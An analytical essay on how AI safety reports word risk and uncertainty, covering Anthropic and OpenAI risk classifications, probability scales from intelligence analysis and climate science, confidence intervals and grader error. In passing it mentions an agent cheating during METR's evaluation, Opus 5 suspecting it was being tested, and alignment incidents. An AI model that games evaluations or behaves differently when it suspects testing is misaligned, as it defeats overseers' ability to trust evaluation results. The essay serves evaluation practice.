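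Their impressions of speed have been unreliable before. In an earlier survey, Anthropic's technical staff put their productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about four times on average, while the company estimated that overall progress had less than doubled. METR, which assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release, suspects that the staff's estimates were too high. Overestimates would make the acceleration look closer to the threshold than it was, so they don't undermine Anthropic's conclusion on speed, but they are a reason to want more than staff impressions on replacement too. Anthropic now tests models on diagnosing problems its engineers have already solved. It expects any model that could replace its researchers to score at least 85%, so readers know in advance what would change the company's mind.

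### Precautionary classifications

A developer may also treat a model as dangerous without concluding that it is. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. In both cards, Anthropic writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model crosses this threshold. The company has "conservatively treated" earlier models as if they crossed it, and applies the same safeguards to the new ones.

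A precautionary classification is a decision about safeguards, and it can be right even if the danger is improbable. If the burden of safeguards is one unit and they would prevent a harm of 100 units, they are worthwhile whenever the probability of that harm is above 1%. Like a strict grader's rejection, the classification can therefore reflect a low threshold for action as much as strong evidence against the model.

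The summary of the Mythos 5.1 card omits the distinction. Anthropic writes there that "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities", but in the detailed section it says only that the model "may cross the CB-1 threshold". Someone who read the summary could reasonably report that Anthropic had found its model capable of helping an amateur make a known weapon.

Anthropic used a firm verb for a conclusion based on thin evidence when it "determined" that Opus 5 did not cross CB-2, the threshold for helping to develop new weapons. On the automated biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 or slightly better, and Anthropic ran no trials with human experts. It relied partly on a small experiment in which models had a day to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its single run. Opus 5 had two runs and delivered 17 unranked designs in one and nothing in the other. If each model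 had a one-in-three chance of finishing any run, Mythos 5 would finish its run and Opus 5 would fail both of its runs about 15% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that it had not run the experiment at scale.

Anthropic had better evidence for Mythos 5.1. Biology experts gave the model a median of 2 out of 4 for how much it helped them, and no expert rated it 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. In the summary, Anthropic says it holds its judgement on CB-2 "with some uncertainty" and that a gap in its testing modestly reduced its confidence.

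| Judgement | Definition | Main evidence | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5: "very low" alignment risk | None for "very low" | Monitoring, tests of covert behaviour, comparison with earlier models | No lower than for earlier models |
| Mythos 5.1: "low" alignment risk | None for "low" | Arguments from the August report, tests of covert behaviour | Reduced after the incidents |
| Mythos 5.1: "low" risk from automated AI research | Threshold defined, but not "low" | Staff experience, benchmark scores, internal measures | Lower than in earlier reports |
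| Mythos 5.1: treated as CB-1 | Threshold defined | Automated tests, comparison with earlier models | Hard to say "with full confidence" |
| Mythos 5.1: below CB-2 | Threshold defined | Expert ratings, trials with people, automated tests | "Some uncertainty" |

Anthropic gives no probability for any of these judgements. It defines its capability thresholds much better than its risk ratings, probably because describing what a model would have to do is easier than estimating how often harm would follow.

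OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also defines its levels by capability. In the April 2025 version, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out such capabilities, which is a weaker claim than saying Astra had them. On 1 September OpenAI classed Astra as Critical.

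A risk classification may be precautionary. When OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High risk in biology in July 2025, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. A reader who sees only the classification can't tell whether the developer demonstrated the capability or couldn't rule it out, so the report has to explain which it was.

Developers don't respond to every unclear result with caution. When a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards reached Anthropic's higher danger range on a test of influence campaigns, the company called the result "inconclusive", reasoning that the test had become too easy and used simulated people. That may be justified, but readers should know why doubt led to stronger precautions in biology but no classification here.

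### Two scales that define such words

Intelligence agencies had this problem much earlier. In 1951, American analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the work, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind. They had all agreed to the sentence, but their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

US Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysts, now assigns a range of probabilities to each term for likelihood. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its own scale. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues set it out in a 2010 guidance note for the panel's authors.

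| Term | Directive 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (IPCC: virtually certain) | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance (IPCC: about as likely as not) | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance (IPCC: exceptionally unlikely) | 1–5% | 0–1% |

An event with a 15% chance is "very unlikely" on the scale intelligence analysts use but only "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale for climate science. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so anything "very unlikely" is "unlikely" too. A developer who adopted either vocabulary would have to say which scale it came from.

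Both scales separate likelihood from confidence. Under Directive 203, analysts state how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. They must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since readers could confuse "high confidence" with "high probability". IPCC authors choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. They add a likelihood only if they can quantify the uncertainty. On the IPCC's confidence scale, "very low" means that a finding has weak support, which is almost the opposite of the reassurance in Anthropic's cards.

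Under the directive's rule, Anthropic could have reported its August change in two sentences, one on whether its estimate of the risk had changed and one on how much the incidents had reduced its confidence. Readers would then have known whether "low" reflected the estimate or the confidence.

The scales are less useful for very small probabilities. Directive 203 stops at 1%, and most people would consider a 1% chance of catastrophe alarming. The IPCC's lowest band includes both 1 in 100 and 1 in a million. Safety reports need finer bands for low probabilities. The UK government's 2023 National Risk Register has somewhat finer ones, with a lowest band of under 0.2% and the next from 0.2% to 1%. It also specifies the period each probability covers, which is two years for malicious threats and five for other risks.

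### How readers interpret the words

A published scale helps only if readers use it. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009), 223 volunteers read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and assigned numbers to its probability terms. Even volunteers who could consult the official definitions gave numbers that differed significantly from the IPCC's meanings.

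In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) repeated the test with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers typically placed the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, taking "very likely" to mean a lower probability and "very unlikely" a higher one. Printing the numerical range next to the term in each sentence brought readers' interpretations closer to the IPCC's and helped them distinguish between terms. This pattern held across the countries and languages.

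Readers interpret probability terms more accurately when the numbers appear right beside them. In *Verbal Probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested the terms of Directive 203 on 924 people. Participants' interpretations matched the directive 32% of the time on average without definitions, and 66% of the time when the range followed each term in brackets. Putting the definitions in a separate table or in a box that appeared under the cursor did not substantially improve the match. A glossary at the back of a 200-page system card would probably do little to help readers interpret its terms as intended.

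These experiments measured whether readers inferred the intended number, not whether they made better decisions with it. They also tested words for probability, whereas "low risk" can also refer to the size of the harm. If the same pattern holds for safety reports, many readers will take "very low" to mean a higher probability than Anthropic intends. *Communicating Environmental Risks* (Harris and Corner, 2011) found that people also give the same term a higher probability when the outcome is severe, which would further raise readers' estimates in a report about catastrophe.

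Developers may worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on how admitting uncertainty affects trust, with 5,780 participants in total. One experiment ran on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as migration or global warming, given either as a plain figure or with a numerical range or a verbal statement that the true figure could be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

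This favours a range over a phrase such as "with some uncertainty". However, most of the facts were ordinary statistics, and people may react differently to a company's estimate of the risk that its own product will cause a catastrophe. Lower trust is also sometimes the right result, because readers should trust a rating based on three runs less than one based on thousands, and a report should make that difference clear.

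### Whether developers should give a number

Developers have good reason to hesitate to publish numerical probabilities, because nobody can count past catastrophes caused by misaligned models and calculate a rate. Even for a failure that testers could observe, they would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it happens less than once in 10,000 attempts. The trials would also have to resemble real use, and Anthropic found that Opus 5 sometimes suspected it was being tested. If a developer published "0.03%" based on its staff's intuition, readers might treat it like a measured failure rate for an aircraft part. The IPCC's guidance supports this hesitation, because it tells authors to state only their confidence when they can't quantify the uncertainty.

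But choosing a word instead of a number still involves guesswork. A company that says risk has risen from "very low" to "low" must have some idea of how large the risk is, and if it doesn't share that idea, readers will supply their own numbers. The company could publish a wide range, such as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and state that this is a judgement. With the range, it should report who gave estimates, what event and period they considered, whether they answered independently, and how far apart their estimates were. Averaging estimates of 0.01% and 5% into one figure would hide the disagreement, which is what readers most need to see.

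Developers could also test how well their staff make such estimates by asking them, before each release, for the probabilities of events that will soon be settled, such as whether outside testers will break a safeguard within a month or whether the next model will pass 85% on Anthropic's engineering test. Their Brier scores would show whether they tend to be overconfident. Skill at predicting test results may not extend to rare disasters, but if events that staff gave a 5% chance regularly happened a third of the time, readers would have a concrete reason to doubt their judgement that a risk is "very low".

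## What official guidance asks evaluation reports to state

Intelligence analysts and climate scientists follow official guidance when they state uncertainty, and AI evaluators now have some of their own. The guidance for AI evaluators is all voluntary, and it deals more with calculating and disclosing uncertainty than with wording it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide to automated tests, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March. An international guide still linked to the draft in July, so NIST had probably not finished the final version by then. NIST also published a report on statistics, AI 800-3, in February.

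The other official guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AAIMES Network), made up of nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (July 2026) is written for outside evaluators who run automated tests. The network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* is Canada's contribution to a series of posts. In the earlier *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network called uncertainty estimates critical and agreed that non-specialists should be able to understand a report's main findings, but its members had not settled how flexible report templates should be or how much evaluators should disclose.

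### 83 correct answers out of 100

In the Canadian post, the network recommends that almost all evaluations include confidence intervals. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% interval is 74% to 89%. The post doesn't name a formula, but the Wilson interval gives these figures.

The plain formula gives an interval of p̂ ± 1.96 standard errors, where p̂ is the observed score and the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). For 83 out of 100, the interval is 76% to 90%. The formula's weakness is that it calculates the standard error from the observed score, while the spread of results depends on the unknown true rate.

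The Wilson method considers every possible true rate p and keeps those that could plausibly have produced the observed score. With z = 1.96, a rate is plausible if

|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For p̂ = 0.83 and n = 100, this is (0.8492 ± 0.0761) / 1.0384, which gives 0.7445 and 0.8911. If the model's true rate is 74.45%, the standard error is 4.4 points and a score of 83% is 1.96 standard errors above the true rate. If the true rate is 89.11%, the standard error is 3.1 points and 83% is 1.96 standard errors below it. The interval extends further below 83% than above it because the standard error is larger at the lower rate.

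The choice of formula matters most for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model gets all 100 questions right, the plain formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which leaves no room for uncertainty, while Wilson's formula gives 96% to 100%.

The network also warns that a model with 87 correct answers may be no better than one with 83, because their intervals overlap. That is right for this pair, but intervals can overlap even when there is strong evidence that one model is better. For example, the intervals for 83 and 93 correct answers overlap (74% to 89% and 86% to 97%). Suppose the second model correctly answered every question the first did, plus ten more. If the models were equally good, all ten differences would favour the same model only about 0.2% of the time. When two models answer the same questions, an evaluator should therefore calculate an interval for the difference between their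 scores.

The interval of 74% to 89% also doesn't account for the grader's mistakes. For example, the grader used earlier to explain the correction formula would, on average, give a score of 83% to a model that was right 90% of the time. That true rate of 90% is just outside the interval. With 10,000 questions, the interval would shrink to between 82% and 84%, well below the true rate. The network mentions a few paragraphs later that a model grader may make systematic mistakes, but a reader who copied only the worked example would not account for them.

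### Accuracy on these questions and on others like them

The Canadian interval is meant to show how the model would do on other questions similar to the 100 it answered. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-3, calls this generalized accuracy and distinguishes it from benchmark accuracy, which is the model's performance on one fixed set of questions. A company that wants a model to answer its customers needs generalized accuracy, while a developer who only wants to know whether an update changed the results on a standard test can use benchmark accuracy.

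A single score can estimate both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but the intervals differ. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because the model might answer the same questions differently next time. Generalized accuracy is also uncertain because other questions might have been easier or harder. In the invented example below, three models each score 83% on 100 questions. The table gives the 95% margins of error in percentage points, using the plain formula.

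| How the model reaches 83% | Benchmark accuracy, 1 run | Benchmark accuracy, 5 runs | Generalized accuracy, 1 run | Generalized accuracy, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on 83 questions, always wrong on 17 | 0 | 0 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Fairly consistent on most questions | 4.0 | 1.8 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| An 83% chance on every question | 7.4 | 3.3 | 7.4 | 3.3 |

Running the test five times would not improve the estimate of the first model's generalized accuracy, because the model would give the same answers each time. Only more questions would help. For the third model, four extra runs would improve the estimate as much as 400 extra questions.

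NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, describes a milder version of this contrast in real results. A set of models averaged about 83% on two tasks, solving word problems about small tables of data and judging whether logical arguments are valid. The models were more consistent from run to run on each table problem, but some table problems were much harder than others. On the logic task, more of the variation came from models changing their answers to the same question. An evaluator with money for more testing would do better to write new table problems but repeat the existing logic questions.

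To separate these sources of variation, Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models, a kind of regression that is common in other fields. In a simple version,

log-odds of a right answer = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the question

The regression estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, usually assuming that the difficulties follow a bell curve. Keller and colleagues used it on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the ordinary formula gave the widest intervals for generalized accuracy. Repeating each question narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further while giving similar scores. Part of the gain presumably comes from pooling, since answers from 22 models give more information about a question's difficulty than answers from one.

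For benchmark accuracy, the ordinary formula gave intervals that were too wide because it allowed for variation in the choice of questions, which was fixed. NIST points out that two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, in which case the results don't establish that one model is better beyond the test.

The estimated difficulties show that chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. This may be because different things are hard for people and for models, or because the labels are wrong. An unusual difficulty can also point to a faulty question. For instance, if the answer key is wrong, the question will look almost impossible because models that answer correctly will be marked wrong.

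The narrower intervals depend on the regression's assumptions, some of which an evaluator can check against the data. Every interval for generalized accuracy also assumes that the questions resemble a random draw from some larger population. Benchmark writers rarely choose questions that way, and no formula can make 100 chemistry questions representative of a company's customer service. All three benchmarks have set answers, so the results are weak evidence about tests that need a grader's judgement.

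### Repeated runs and faulty answer keys

According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST asks evaluators to quantify the uncertainty that comes from variation in the model's answers and from the choice of questions. It warns that this analysis may miss other influences, such as prompt format. Evaluators should also consider publishing results for each question and qualify their claims. NIST's draft lists releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. Of these practices, it would help outsiders most in checking a grader, because they could judge the same outputs again.

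The Princeton University researchers support these practices but want NIST to treat repeated runs as essential, whereas the draft presents them mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They tested 14 models and ran each task five times. They argue that two models with the same accuracy can differ in a way that matters to users, because people can take over the tasks a model always fails but can't plan around a model that fails different tasks each time.

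They also found that grading errors distort some measurements more than others. Some answer keys were wrong on τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. An agent that solved one of these tasks and reported high confidence looked overconfident because the key marked it as a failure. When the researchers used only tasks with verified keys, nearly all agents scored better at predicting their own success. An evaluator who reports a model's calibration should therefore check the answer key first.

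### What evaluators should disclose about graders

The most detailed requests for information about graders come from outside government. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The table compares their requests with the network's.

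| Guidance | When people grade | When a model grades |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian post | Disclose the rubric | Disclose the prompt and the model version, and say how far people audited the scores |
| The network's guide | Outside its scope | Validate the grader against human verdicts on a representative sample, check its bias and calibration, keep its logs |
| STREAM | Describe the graders and how they worked, and state how often they agreed | Describe the model, any changes to it and the process, and say whether anyone compared it with people or other model graders |

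In the Canadian post, the network also recommends that human reviewers spot-check a model grader's verdicts to catch and correct mistakes. If a reviewer rechecks 50 verdicts and finds no mistakes, the grader could still be wrong up to about 6% of the time (at 95% confidence). Any mistakes that reviewers don't find also remain in the score, so a report should state how many verdicts they checked and how many they overturned.

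None of the requests in the table is for separate rates of false acceptance and false rejection. Suppose that 80 of 100 outputs are right and a grader agrees with people on 90 of the 100. If its ten errors are all false acceptances, it accepts half of the wrong outputs and gives a pass rate of 90%. If they are all false rejections, it rejects every wrong output and gives a pass rate of 70%. An evaluator could truthfully write "validated against human judgement, 90% agreement" in both cases.

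The network does suggest some ways to deal with grader error, including several graders, several rubrics and prediction-powered inference. It also tells evaluators to use the same grader and rubric for every model they compare. That is sensible, but it makes scores comparable only if the grader grades all the models alike. Mistral Large accepted far more of Qwen's right answers than of Gemma's.

The network also advises evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on one part of a benchmark and report results on another, typically 20% to 30% of the questions. The same reasoning applies to rubrics. If an evaluator rewrites a rubric until the grader agrees with people on certain outputs, the grader will agree with people more on those outputs than on new ones. But reporting on fewer questions makes the score less certain. If an evaluator reports on a quarter of a 200-question benchmark, a score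 of 84% on those 50 questions has an interval of 71% to 92%, compared with 78% to 88% for the full set. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning.

### What the network's guide leaves out

The network's guide does not cover how to interpret results. It also excludes expert assessment, which the network describes as judging whether AI systems can do specialised tasks at a professional level. The network says that tests of agents need further guidance from elsewhere.

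These exclusions cover much of what made the earlier cases difficult. GDPval is an expert assessment. METR had difficulty deciding how to count cheating by an agent when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's "very low" is an interpretation of many results together. A developer could follow the guide exactly and still summarise the results as "very low" without defining the phrase.

Excluding experts also weakens the advice the guide does give. An evaluator who validates a model grader on legal memos needs lawyers to supply the human verdicts, but the network doesn't explain how many lawyers should judge each memo or what to do when they disagree. Both choices affect the grader's measured error rate.

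In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to explain how their conclusion about risk relates to the test results and what results would have changed it. Developers should also report how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether there were notable disagreements. These criteria would have been useful for the risk ratings in Anthropic's system cards, but the current version of STREAM covers only question-based tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It also covers only reporting, so a badly designed test can meet every criterion if the developer describes it fully.

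Developers sometimes have good reason not to publish details of such tests. STREAM lets them give sensitive information to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report. This would have partly made up for METR not naming the benchmark scores it relied on.

### How often reports comply

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. It counted 23 criteria instead of 28, apparently because some are alternatives, such as those for human and model graders. Each of 16 criteria was met at least partly by at least one report, including 8 in full, and no report met the other 7.

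The 16 combine the best parts of all three reports, so they make each report look better than it is. When each test is judged separately, the best-documented one in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. The developers also left out different information. All three used a version of the same virology test, but only Google gave labelled confidence intervals for it and, unlike the others, omitted the scores of human experts. None of the developers gave an example question from any test or said what evidence would have overturned their conclusions.

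Omitting how a test was scored could change what readers conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test when asked to pick one correct answer. The test's designers later recommended asking for every correct answer, which is harder, and in that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden a real improvement in a potentially dangerous skill.

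The three reports came out before STREAM, so these counts show what developers disclosed unprompted, and newer reports may disclose more. Reed and colleagues all helped write the standard they applied. Two of them usually scored each test independently. The three then settled disagreements together and invited the companies to object, but they accept that reasonable people could score the tests differently.

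*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) attempts a much larger count, using an online tool that gathers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and flags missing information. Of the results, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, most often the limit on output length or the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. A comparison between developers' and outsiders' reports was possible for 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark. In these, the developers gave none of the basic settings, and the outsiders gave 16.6% of them on average.

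Reuel and colleagues also report that the median benchmark has documentation for only 3 of the 28 fields they look for (10.7%). This figure probably exaggerates the problem. Much of the documentation comes from separate "benchmark cards", and the project had matched cards for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark probably has no matched card, even if its designers described it thoroughly in a paper. Some of the gaps may therefore be in the project's own collection, although Reuel and colleagues attribute them to the public record.

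The finding about repeated tests is more worrying for anyone who relies on a single score. Of the pairings of model and benchmark, 98.2% had a result from only one party. Scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups of results from more than one organisation. The threshold ignores sampling error, so some of those differences may be due to chance, particularly on short benchmarks.

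The 96.5% figure covers settings for how the tested model produced its answers, not how those answers were graded. A report could include all of these settings without mentioning that another model graded the answers. Neither project gives the number of reports that state their graders' error rates.

### Whether the guidance improves decisions

Nobody appears to have tested whether any of this guidance helps readers make better decisions. McCaslin and colleagues had five people score two reports with a late draft of STREAM to see whether they applied it consistently. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people in technical and policy roles, and one said "it's huge" how much time the cards save. Saving time is useful, but it doesn't ensure that readers reach the right conclusion. Reuel and colleagues plan more systematic studies of how people use the tool.

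The experiments on probability words showed that readers understand a term better when its range is printed beside it. Evaluators might hope that intervals and error rates help in the same way, and a trial could test this. Researchers would choose pairs of models for which extensive hand-checking had established the better one. In some pairs the better model would have the higher raw score, and in others the grader's mistakes would have put the worse model ahead. Half of the readers would see only the raw scores, and the rest would also see the intervals and the grader's error rates for each model. If the second group more often declined to choose in both kinds of pair, the extra information would only have made them more cautious. It would have improved their decisions if they stopped picking the worse model when it had the higher score, but still picked the better model when it was ahead.
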